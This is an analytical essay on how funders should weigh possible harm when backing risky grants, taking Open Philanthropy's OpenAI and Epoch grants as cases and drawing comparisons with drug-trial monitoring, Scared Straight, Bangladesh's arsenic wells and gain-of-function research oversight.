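In replies to Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, two commenters described how people in machine learning saw the risk. One reported that most machine-learning researchers thought people who worried about superintelligence were cranks who had read too much science fiction. Another had worked at a machine-learning start-up where people took the worry seriously, but their models struggled with simple language tasks, and none of them could imagine how solving such problems would suddenly lead to a general superintelligence. These researchers and start-up staff were better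 qualified than Hoffman to judge the technology of 2017. A funder who trusted them would have thought acceleration hardly worth considering, but would also have had little reason to want a seat on OpenAI's board.

A made-up example shows how useful a warning can be. Suppose a funder makes 200 grants, ten of which will do serious harm. Critics object in writing to nine of those ten, but also to 38 of the 190 harmless grants. Of the 47 grants that drew objections, nine, or 19%, will do serious harm, compared with 5% of all the grants, so the funder would be foolish to ignore an objection. But if it cancelled every grant that drew one, it would lose 38 harmless grants, perhaps including its most successful, to prevent nine harmful ones.

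Nobody seems to have measured how often critics of Open Philanthropy's early grants were right. A researcher could pick 50 of those grants at random, find every public objection made before the money went out, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to score how specific each objection was. Comparing the scored objections with the outcomes would show whether the critics were good forecasters in general or were right only about OpenAI.

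### Three questions about the OpenAI grant

Critics who say the harm was foreseeable may mean that Open Philanthropy could have known the harm was possible, could have known how likely it was, or would have decided differently with that knowledge.

The funder could have known that harm was possible, since it had published its own thoughts on speeding up AI and had cited Alexander. It couldn't have known the particular path OpenAI would take, but it didn't need to know that to foresee the possibility of harm.

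The probability was much harder to know. Hoffman, the grant's sharpest early critic, thought OpenAI's research was probably irrelevant to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came early, and it has so far proved the better forecaster on this point. That makes its silence about acceleration harder to excuse, because a funder with this view had more reason than Hoffman to estimate the effect of helping OpenAI move faster.

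Even a good estimate might not have changed the decision. In the made-up example used earlier to test Greenblatt's trade, the grant's benefits and harms were equal if it sped up AI by about five weeks. If Open Philanthropy had estimated a 20% chance of a six-month speed-up and an 80% chance of none, the expected speed-up would also have been about five weeks, making the decision a toss-up. At a 5% chance, the expected speed-up falls to nine days, and the grant looks good. If the board seat was worth half as much as in the example, a 10% chance would have made the decision a toss-up.

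To show that Open Philanthropy should have refused to make the grant, a critic would have to argue that it was fairly likely to have a large effect on the speed of AI development, and nobody is known to have published such an estimate in 2017. Open Philanthropy could instead have changed the form of the grant, since OpenAI had originally asked only for money for safety research. The evidence supports a complaint that Open Philanthropy published no analysis of a danger it already knew about, but not Fowler's claim that the grant was so obviously bad that the people behind it should no longer have a say.

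### What asking Epoch would have revealed

It is harder for critics to argue that a funder could have foreseen Mechanize, because there was less written warning beforehand. The reader who questioned Epoch's 2022 announcement was worried about its publications, and nobody is known to have warned that Epoch's staff would leave to speed up automation themselves.

The founders' opinions were easier to discover. Open Philanthropy could probably have learned of Barnett's doubts about AI risk from his published writing, at least before its later grants. In its 2023 appeal, Epoch did not promise to slow AI down, so a careful reader could have noticed that the group's leaders might come to favour faster AI without breaking any commitment.

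Asking would have told a funder something, but how much depends on when it asked. In 2022 Sevilla might have given a more worried answer than he gave in 2025. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy could have asked Epoch's senior staff whether they wanted AI to arrive sooner and whether they would work for a company that tried to speed it up. It would probably have heard a range of opinions, which is normal in a group that studies an uncertain question. It could have learned about Mechanize only if someone was already planning it, and there is no public evidence that anyone was.

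The same questions would have been more useful by early 2025, and the FrontierMath dispute had given Open Philanthropy another reason to ask them. Besiroglu and Erdil must have been preparing to leave before the announcement in April, the month of Open Philanthropy's $8.5 million grant. If Open Philanthropy had asked Epoch that spring whether any senior staff expected to leave, and for where, it might have learned of the plan before it paid the grant. Besiroglu and Erdil could also have declined to answer, as people with a new company often do.

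A funder could therefore have foreseen that some of Epoch's staff would join or found AI companies, because people who understand AI trends are valuable to such companies. But a funder couldn't have foreseen how likely they were to found one with Mechanize's aims, at least until shortly before they did. Knowing this probably wouldn't have stopped the grants, since Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026, after Mechanize's founders had left. None of that money could pay the founders' salaries, but the risk that other staff would follow them was already publicly known.

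## How to count harm in a portfolio of long shots

A funder that foresees a possible harm still has to decide how much it should count, when it expects most of its grants to fail anyway. Suppose each grant costs 1 unit, which might be $1 million. It has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 94% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of doing some harm, h. Its expected net value is

0.01 × 1,000 − 1 − 0.05h = 9 − 0.05h

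| Size of the harm (h) | Expected net value | Value if harms count as zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 9 |
| 180 | 0 | 9 |
| 500 | −16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | −41 | 9 |

The grant stops being worthwhile once the harm exceeds 180. That is less than a fifth of the size of a hit, but the harm is five times as likely as a hit. A funder that records harmful misses as zero calculates a value of 9 in every row.

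A funder that ignores harm will also choose worse grants. Suppose one project has a 1% chance of a hit worth 900 and a 5% chance of a harm of 20, so its expected value is 8. A more aggressive project has a 1.2% chance of the same hit and a 5% chance of a harm of 500, so its expected value is about −14. The funder values them at 9 and 11 and picks the aggressive one. If bolder projects tend to have both a higher chance of a hit and a larger potential harm, this funder will keep picking the most dangerous projects.

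In its current statement on hits-based giving, Coefficient Giving says that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, and that it aims for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". But the disappointments it lists are all harmless. Its funding for gene drives (a way of spreading altered genes through mosquito populations) hasn't yet saved lives, Congress never authorized most of the pandemic funding its grantees had asked for, and some scientific projects stalled.

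### Why an investor can ignore these losses

*High risk high reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares philanthropy to venture capital and argues that donors should be comfortable with many failures. It reports that in the best venture funds about 20% of deals produce 90% of the returns, and that 40% of venture deals return less than the investors put in.

An investor can be comfortable because limited liability caps his loss at his stake. With the odds in the example, his expected profit is 9 units whatever h is, because other people bear the harm. When FTX collapsed, its investors lost what they had put in, while its customers couldn't withdraw their savings.

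*Hits- or misses-based giving* (2022), another forum post, objects to the analogy because a philanthropist has to count such harm. The post's example, in which a campaign about biological weapons gives terrorists ideas and wrecks the American economy, is far-fetched, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

### A hundred grants, one uncertainty

Investors also protect themselves by spreading their money. This works for a philanthropist when grants fail for unrelated reasons, but much less well when the grants all depend on the same assumption.

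Suppose a funder makes 100 grants to strengthen safety-minded AI companies through research, staff and advice. Each grant does 10 units of good if strengthening such companies is good for the world, or 8 units of harm if it is bad because it intensifies the race. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good, so the expected value is 2.8 units per grant, or 280 in total.

The grants share one assumption, so nearly all of them will turn out well or nearly all will turn out badly. There is a 40% chance that the funder does 800 units of harm, and making a thousand smaller grants wouldn't reduce that chance. If each grant instead had an independent 60% chance of turning out well, the chance of a net loss would be about 0.1%.

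The expected value is 280 either way, but the shared assumption should change the decisions of even a funder that cares only about the average. If the funder could find out whether strengthening these companies is good, it would make all the grants if it is and none if it isn't, for an expected value of 600. The answer would therefore be worth 320 units, a hundred times what it would be worth to someone considering a single grant. A funder with a portfolio like this should spend far more on testing its main assumption than on vetting any one grantee.

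A funder could also hedge by funding people who would do the most good if the assumption were false, such as campaigners for slower AI development or researchers who study how companies provoke one another. Coefficient Giving already divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good. This protects its malaria work from a mistake about AI, but it doesn't protect its AI grants from a mistake they all share.

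### Adding up the harms

The simplest rule is to count harm at its full size in the expected value. Coefficient Giving describes this as its ideal, but says that in practice it often just considers the best and worst plausible cases.

Applying the rule requires numbers that nobody knows. In the first example, if the chance of a harm of 500 rises from 1% to 2% and everything else stays the same, the grant's value falls from 4 to −1, and the funder should refuse it instead of approving it. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk when the project is the first of its kind. Grantmakers' errors also probably lean towards optimism, because they spend their time with applicants who believe in their projects. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants.

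### Losses that nobody can undo

Some people would give extra weight to irreversible harm. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues for this in *Principles for the AGI race* (2024). He fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, and thinks this is the right stance "in the face of unrecoverable failures".

Irreversibility matters partly because it takes away the chance to learn and change course. A fuller calculation can account for this without giving irreversible harm special weight. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 20 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Going ahead now, with no chance to stop later, is worth 12 − 8 = 4. If waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect but reduce the benefit by 3 units, waiting is worth 0.6 × 17 = 10.2, since the funder would drop a harmful project.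 But if the funder could start now and stop after a year, having done only 2 units of harm, starting now would be worth 12 − 0.8 = 11.2, which is better than waiting.

Publishing a method or creating a new competitor is very hard to undo, so acceleration probably counts as an irreversible harm. But refusing a grant can be irreversible too. A seat on OpenAI's board was available for $30 million in 2017 and isn't now. A later grant also can't bring back someone who dies of a disease that earlier AI might have cured. An extra penalty that applies only to harms from acting would leave out these losses.

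### Doing harm and failing to help

Many people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to save one, even if both end up equally badly off. On this view, a funder can't simply subtract the people it harms from the people it helps, and it needs a much better reason to make a grant that puts others at risk than to leave the money unspent.

One of Saunders's principles is a version of this constraint. He would not impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He wrote that benefits of 1.1 times the costs wouldn't be enough, but ten times might be if the person deciding were confident they hadn't made a tenfold error. In the first example, the expected benefit is 9 after subtracting the cost of the grant. A tenfold margin would allow an expected harm of at most 0.9, so the largest acceptable h falls from 180 to 18.

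Applying the constraint requires deciding which harms a funder does and which it only fails to prevent. One reader of Saunders's post proposed leaving out harms that arise through a long and unpredictable chain of events, such as a well-meant policy that eventually makes an AI takeover more likely. That would excuse many grants for training and research, but would less easily excuse paying the general expenses of a laboratory trying to advance AI.

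The same reader gave the example of three people who shoot a man in the head at the same moment. Each is responsible for a large part of his death, even though he would still have died if any one of them hadn't fired. Someone who accepts this can't defend a harmful grant by saying that other donors would have paid. That defence does work in an expected value calculation, if other donors really would have paid.

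### Luck and blame

These rules are for making decisions. Judging a funder afterwards raises a further problem, because two equally careful funders can get very different results. The obvious answer is to judge only the decision, since counting the result seems to be outcome bias, though some philosophers doubt that it is merely a bias.

*Moral Luck* (Nagel 1979) describes a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly for the brakes, although he was equally negligent. Nagel thinks big decisions under uncertainty work the same way. Someone who starts a violent revolution can know beforehand that success will justify him and that failure will make him responsible for a great deal of pointless suffering, so Nagel argues that the later verdict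 isn't just a change of mood. But he thinks some acts are so risky that no result could make them right.

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" and illustrated it with a painter, based loosely on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, and that the painter couldn't know beforehand whether he would succeed. He also thought that failing for lack of great talent would show that the project was a mistake, while failing because of an injury on the voyage would not. Critics and defenders of the OpenAI grant disagree in much the same way about whether the loss of the board seat shows that a seat could never have restrained OpenAI, or only that the directors handled one week in November 2023 badly.

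Nagel and Williams's position conflicts with the Control Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes as the idea that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control. *Moral Luck* reports that one way to reconcile this principle with the truck driver's feelings is to say that a person whose act leads to a death is responsible for more than someone who did the same thing harmlessly, but may not be more to blame.

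If two funders make equally careless grants and only one does damage, both deserve the same criticism, but only one has damage to repair. A funder should therefore examine its successful grants as carefully as its harmful ones, since a reckless grant that happened to succeed is just as good a reason to change how the funder makes decisions.

### When one approval is enough

The examples so far have involved one funder. When there are several, they can do harm more often as a group than any of them would alone, even if all of them are careful and act in good faith.

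Suppose a project would do 1 unit of net harm and several funders assess it independently. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each funder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project is worthwhile. If the project needs only one funder, its chance of getting funded is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ, where N is the number of funders.

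| Funders | Chance that at least one says yes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The group's average judgment may be excellent, but the most optimistic person decides. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

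Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should act less readily than their own judgement suggests. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a larger expected benefit before going ahead. If the true values of projects are spread around zero as widely as the errors in funders' estimates, each of two funders should act only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. Majority voting also does well in their model, but giving everyone a veto doesn't, because the most pessimistic person then decides and blocks good projects.

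Hits-based giving is especially exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because its funders look for projects that others have neglected. Those others may have passed over a project because it was strange, or because they noticed a danger. Coefficient Giving also doesn't require its own staff to agree on a grant. The problem may get worse as Anthropic's employees start giving their money away, since an applicant rejected by one donor as too dangerous will have many others to ask.

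The model overstates the problem for a small field, though. It assumes that funders make errors independently, but AI safety funders read the same essays and often know one another. If they all made the same error, the chance that at least one said yes would stay at 16% regardless of the number of funders, but they also couldn't correct one another's mistakes.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more basic objection, that history doesn't support so much caution. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, probably couldn't have won a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that a lot of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, but reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that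 a bias towards acting alone did them good. It's debatable whether today's AI philanthropists are too deferential, but a funder that prides itself on backing unpopular ideas probably isn't.

### Why paying for results can reward harm

Because harm is so hard to predict, funders might prefer to pay only for projects that have turned out well. In an impact market, investors fund a charitable project at the start in return for certificates. If the project succeeds, a philanthropist buys the certificates and the investors make a profit. In *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander, the blogger who had worried about OpenAI's openness in 2015, compared this to venture capital.

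The comparison also holds for the flaw. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out that the certificates of a disastrous project are worth nothing, just like those of a project that had no effect. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 20% chance of doing $5 million worth of harm. Its expected value is −$900,000. But an investor who can sell the certificates for $1 million if things go well should pay up to $100,000 for them today, even if everyone agrees the project is a terrible idea. Betting against the certificates wouldn't help because, as one participant in a discussion of the argument noted, anyone who sold them short at less than $100,000 would lose money on average.

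Buyers could promise to pay no more than a project's expected value at the outset, however well it turned out. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would work. Many buyers would find it simpler to pay for whatever results they liked, and one careless buyer with enough money could set the price. Hindsight bias would also make a lucky gamble look like a sensible one.

Readers suggested making the people behind a project deposit money that they would lose if it did harm, or buy insurance that would pay for the damage. The advantage of insurance is that the insurer has to estimate the risk beforehand and loses money if the estimate is too low. But the project has to buy the policy at the start, when its founders may not yet plan to sell certificates. And the harm that matters most here is a global catastrophe, which no insurer could pay for.

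Three people building such a market replied that they had spent nine months almost entirely on its downsides. They argued that prizes already reward lucky gambles, and that anyone with money can already pay for results. They also thought the benefits were large, because a funder that expects a tenth of its projects to succeed would have to assess only that tenth, and investors would find good projects the funder had never heard of. This is a fair case for experimenting where failures are harmless, but a poor one for AI companies, where the harm could far exceed what investors stand to lose.

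Ordinary grantmaking can have a milder form of the same flaw. If grantmakers build their careers on a few famous hits and nobody tracks the harm, their reward can't fall below zero either.

### The cost of too much caution

All of these rules would stop some good projects as well as bad ones. In the first example, a grant with a possible harm of 100 is worth 4 units. A funder that counted harms double would value it at −1 and refuse it. It would give up 400 units of good over 100 such grants.

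The reader who raised the shooting example thought a tenfold margin would probably be crippling for many people working on AI, although it might still be a good policy. The reader expected that honest and responsible people would hardly ever take an action that risked great harm, while less scrupulous people would carry on. In reply, Saunders said he no longer endorsed a tenfold margin for the risk of human extinction. He suggested requiring a 95% chance of being net positive instead, after allowing for one's own bias. He was still suspicious of anyone who goes ahead when the benefits and harms exactly balance.

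Taken literally, the new standard would be even stricter for a hits-based funder, since 99% of the grants in the first example do no good. It makes more sense if it requires 95% confidence that the grant is a good bet. Another reader preferred to ask how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, and whether they broadly agreed. That standard is also hard to meet in a small field, but outsiders can at least check it.

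The value lost by refusing a risky grant also depends on the alternatives. If the funder can replace the risky grant worth 4 units with a safe one worth 3, refusing loses 1 unit, not 4. The loss is large mainly when the risky project is the only way to reach an important goal, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy believed about getting close to a leading AI laboratory.

### The OpenAI grant under two rules

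Two of these rules lead to different conclusions about the OpenAI grant. The comparison assumes, as in the earlier example, that the board seat led to 100 extra person-years of alignment work at OpenAI, and that 1,000 people elsewhere lost working time because AI arrived sooner. It leaves out what else the $30 million could have bought.

| Speed-up | Safety work lost | Expected value | Tenfold margin |
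| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | Approve | Approve |
| 3 days | 8 person-years | Approve | Approve |
| 1 week | 19 person-years | Approve | Refuse |
| 4 weeks | 77 person-years | Approve | Refuse |
| 8 weeks | 153 person-years | Refuse | Refuse |

The two rules give different answers for any speed-up between about four days and five weeks, which includes the central estimate of one week. At one week, the benefit is five times the harm, which is enough to justify the grant by expected value but only half of what the stricter rule requires. Two people could therefore accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy should have made the grant.

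They would probably disagree more if the benefit were a long shot. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it was willing to invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". Suppose the seat had a one-in-five chance of producing 500 person-years of alignment work and otherwise achieved nothing, while the grant was certain to speed up AI by a week. The expected benefit would still be 100 person-years and the expected harm 19, but the grant would have an 80% chance of doing only harm. That chance makes no difference under the expected value rule, but someone who objects to imposing risks on others may find it unacceptable.

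The rules also differ on whether a donor can discount the harm of a grant because other donors would have replaced the money. The one-week estimate assumes that OpenAI would have found 80% of the money elsewhere. Without that discount, the speed-up is 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 months, a loss of 92 person-years of safety work. The benefit is then only about 1.1 times the harm, which Saunders gave as an example of too small a margin.

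## How harm is counted in medicine, aid and pathogen research

Every rule for weighing harm relies on an estimate of that harm, which requires someone to have looked for it. Medical researchers routinely look for harm, but funders of social programmes, aid projects and research on dangerous viruses do so less consistently, and often started only after something had gone wrong.

### Drug trials

Most drug trials randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group, which gets a placebo or the usual treatment. Researchers then record what happens to both groups, including events that seem unrelated to the drug. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an adverse event, which is anything medically bad that happens to a participant, from an adverse reaction, which is an event that someone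 attributes to the treatment.

A doctor who records a heart attack as an adverse event in a drug trial doesn't have to decide what caused it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients on the drug have heart attacks, compared with 15 of 1,000 on the placebo. Nobody can tell which of the 30 patients would have avoided one without the drug, but the comparison suggests that the drug caused about half of the 30 heart attacks.

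In many drug trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so they can't see harm building up. Large trials therefore often have a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board compares the results of patients who are getting the drug with those of patients who aren't while the trial is running, and can recommend stopping it.

People whose heartbeat is irregular after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. In 1989 its board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. In the full count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). All of these patients had qualified for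 the trial because a drug had suppressed their irregular beats, so a doctor who checked only the heartbeat would have thought the treatment was working.

Independent monitoring costs money, and many studies are too safe to need it. In November, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released a draft policy that would require an approved safety plan for all NIH-supported clinical research, but whether a study needed independent monitors would depend on its risk (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research*).

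Researchers also have to publish the harms they find. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* notes that CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, had only one item on harms in its 2001 version. Evidence of poor reporting led to a separate CONSORT guideline for harms in 2004, which was updated in 2022. Under this guideline, researchers should define in advance which harms they will look for and explain how and when they will assess them.

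Many clinical trials still don't report harms fully. In *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, a review of eight trials, the trials followed a median of 50% of the 2022 recommendations for reporting harms, and the best followed 64%. In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery had fully defined their outcomes in advance, including both benefits and harms. A checklist evidently doesn't do much good unless journals and funders insist on it.

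### Prison visits for teenagers

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers who have begun to commit offences to meet inmates in high-security prisons, in the hope that a frightening day will put them off crime. The programmes cost little and at first seem harmless.

Anthony Petrosino and colleagues collected the randomised trials of such visits for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical and social research. They found nine trials with 946 participants and could combine the results of seven. The odds of offending were about 1.7 times as high for teenagers who went on a visit as for those who did not. At that ratio, if 30% of the teenagers who did not visit offended, about 42% of the visitors would. The margin of error was wide, but even its lower end was above 1, the value for no effect.

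A charity that followed only the visitors could have reported that 58% of them stayed out of trouble, and many donors would have called that a success. The share of MATS alumni who work in AI safety is also reported without a comparison group, so it couldn't reveal harm if MATS were doing any, though that doesn't suggest it is.

The trials were American, mostly small, and decades old, and they don't show why the visits backfired. Still, *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions* describes the approach as discredited and reports similarly poor results for programmes modelled on military boot camps.

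### The wells of Bangladesh

In the 1970s and 1980s the government of Bangladesh, with money from UNICEF, encouraged people to dig wells so that they could stop drinking from ponds and rivers that gave them diarrhoea. *Identifying the hidden costs of a public health success* (Rosenzweig, 2014) reports that 95% of the population came to rely on wells, diarrhoeal disease fell substantially, and people grew taller and heavier.

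But the well water turned out to contain natural arsenic in 59 of the country's 64 districts. Rosenzweig estimated that 57 million people were exposed to levels above the World Health Organization's standard through drinking, cooking and irrigation. Another estimate, for drinking water alone, is 45 million. The early results looked excellent because a child who stops drinking from a dirty pond may be healthier within weeks, while arsenic poisoning can take years to show.

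After the discovery in 1994, a huge public health campaign led a fifth of the population to give up their backyard wells. Many of the alternatives were further away and more likely to contain faeces. Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011) noted in an early draft of their study that people widely believed the switch had saved many lives.

*Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) compares death rates over time between households in the same village that had a reason to abandon their wells and those that didn't. It reports that after the campaign, child mortality was 46% higher in the households encouraged to switch. If 50 of every 1,000 children would have died anyway, that would mean 23 more deaths per 1,000.

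This wasn't a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also found no measurable effect of arsenic on life expectancy in the area. The Cato Institute's *Throwing the Baby Out with the Drinking Water*, a brief based on the study, treats that finding as a further reason to promote shallow wells, at least for young children. But arsenic can make people ill without killing them, and a full comparison would have to count that illness. Even so, a decision to stop a harmful programme has to take into account what people will do instead.

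### Lawsuits and complaints

Britain's aid budget paid for a 1992 British Geological Survey report on groundwater in Bangladesh. The survey's scientists had tested for 31 elements, but not arsenic, according to Casemine's *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter, later sued the survey's parent body over his arsenic poisoning. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), an article on an earlier stage of the case, mentions 699 other villagers who had also been poisoned.

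In July 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Sutradhar's claim had no reasonable prospect of success, so it never went to trial. He had complained that the scientists failed to test for arsenic and that their report implied there was none. Tettenborn (2006) explained in *Duties of care* that the first complaint concerned an omission, and English law doesn't normally hold people liable for omissions. The second complaint failed because the scientists owed him no duty of care.

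To decide whether such a duty exists, a court asks whether the damage was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship, and whether it would be fair to impose the duty. *Hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning*, by the law firm Thompsons, says Sutradhar failed on all three. It says that nobody knew then that the wells contained arsenic, and that Bangladesh's government had neither asked for the report nor relied on it. *Poisoned Wells*, however, says the authorities reasonably took the report to mean that the water was safe.

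Sutradhar would have struggled to prove negligence even if the court had found a duty of care. According to a passage of the judgment quoted in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, the scientists had only failed to question "the current orthodoxy" that testing for arsenic was unnecessary. The Mail & Guardian reported one reaction to the ruling, that it left nobody responsible for the suffering of millions.

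The case was about people who wrote a report, and a donor who pays for something harmful might be in a different position. But someone suing an AI company's donor for speeding up AI would probably have even more trouble than Sutradhar, who could show that he had drunk the water and that it had poisoned him.

Development banks offer people a way to complain without suing. Since 1993, two or more people have been able to go to the World Bank's Inspection Panel if they believe that a bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the bank broke its own policies. The panel reports to the bank's board, not to the staff who approved the project. It can't stop a project or award compensation.

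The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, has had a similar office since 1999. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for a coal power station on the coast of Gujarat, in India. Fishing communities complained about the damage, and in 2013 the office, after an independent investigation, agreed with much of their complaint and found serious faults in how the IFC had assessed and supervised the project. The IFC's management disputed much of this, and some of the villagers sued in the United States. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor that the IFC did not have absolute immunity. Lower courts then dismissed the case because most of the relevant conduct had taken place in India, and the villagers couldn't make the IFC act on the office's findings.

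### Research on dangerous viruses

Nobody can recall a virus once it has spread, so funders of virus research try to identify possible harms in advance. The hardest cases involve gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other agent in ways that may make it more harmful or contagious. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines.

In 2014 NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, a grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China as a partner. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plan to build hybrid viruses came under the pause. EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that the hybrids could cause disease, and offered to stop if any of them grew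 unexpectedly well. NIH let the work continue on the condition that if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth would stop all experiments with it and send in the data.

This was a good condition as written, because it had a number, a comparison and a required response. The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from HHS, the US health department that includes NIH, records how it failed. NIH left the condition out of the 2017 renewal by mistake. In 2018 it added a weaker version, which required EcoHealth to notify NIH at once but no longer to stop automatically. EcoHealth's report for the year to May 2019 was due that September but arrived in August 2021. NIH then noticed an experiment that had possibly exceeded the tenfold limit, and there was no evidence that EcoHealth had notified the responsible officials.

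EcoHealth replied that it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts thought that report more likely described a different experiment. The Wuhan laboratory's notebooks might have settled the question, but NIH asked for them twice and never got them.

NIH was also at fault. The government's own auditors titled their audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*. According to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023), NIH did not follow up on the missing report until nearly two years after it was due.

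The health department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024, more than four and a half years after the report was due. In January 2025 it extended the ban to 14 May 2029 (HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025)). None of this shows that EcoHealth's work caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and Democratic staff on the congressional committee that investigated EcoHealth concluded that it had not, though they criticised EcoHealth's conduct.

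New rules for all such research were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his staff to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The staff missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

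The replacement finally came on 20 July 2026, as the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research at all. They may fund work that could potentially lead to it, but only after a review with several steps:

- The lead scientist checks the proposal against a list of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and signs a statement about the result.
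- If the proposal might qualify, the scientist's institution reviews the risks and benefits. It needs a panel of at least five experts without conflicts of interest.
- If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the scientist and the panel write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
- A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

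The rules also treat an experiment as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider such an outcome possible yet highly unlikely. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was safe. A scientist whose work unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

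The system still has large gaps. The agencies set up the "independent" review body themselves, and its members include officials. The ban doesn't cover laboratories funded entirely by private money, although institutions with any federal funding must report privately funded research of this kind once a year. Microbiologists object that the ban is too broad. Their professional society said it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

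The new system may not be running yet. In July, NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until the review body existed and NIH had issued its own guidance. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, but NIH doesn't appear to have announced either.

### What would work for AI grants

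The easiest practice to copy is adverse event reporting. An AI safety funder could record every grantee or trainee who moves to capabilities work, and every funded method or benchmark that an AI company adopts, before deciding whether the grant was responsible. It could also decide which harms to look for before making a grant. The review questions Open Philanthropy published for its OpenAI grant did not cover acceleration. A funder that checks only whether a company employs more alignment researchers could, like the doctors who watched the heartbeat, miss the outcome it cares about most.

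Randomised trials would work for training programmes. MATS could draw lots among applicants close to the cut-off, then compare the careers of those it admitted and those it turned away. Enrolling enough people would take time. If 12 of 100 admitted applicants and 6 of 100 rejected ones ended up in capabilities jobs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the programme made no difference. With 400 people in each group, the same gap would appear by chance only about one time in 300. But the trial would measure only where people went to work, which isn't enough to work out how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

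A grant to OpenAI can't be studied in a randomised trial, because there is no identical company that went without the money. If the grant brought powerful AI forward by about a week, which is the central estimate, the effect is far too small to detect in the history of the industry. A monitoring board would therefore have no death counts to compare. It could still check whether the company had kept its promises and whether the funder's reasons for the grant still held, and it would be more useful if its members had no friends at the company.

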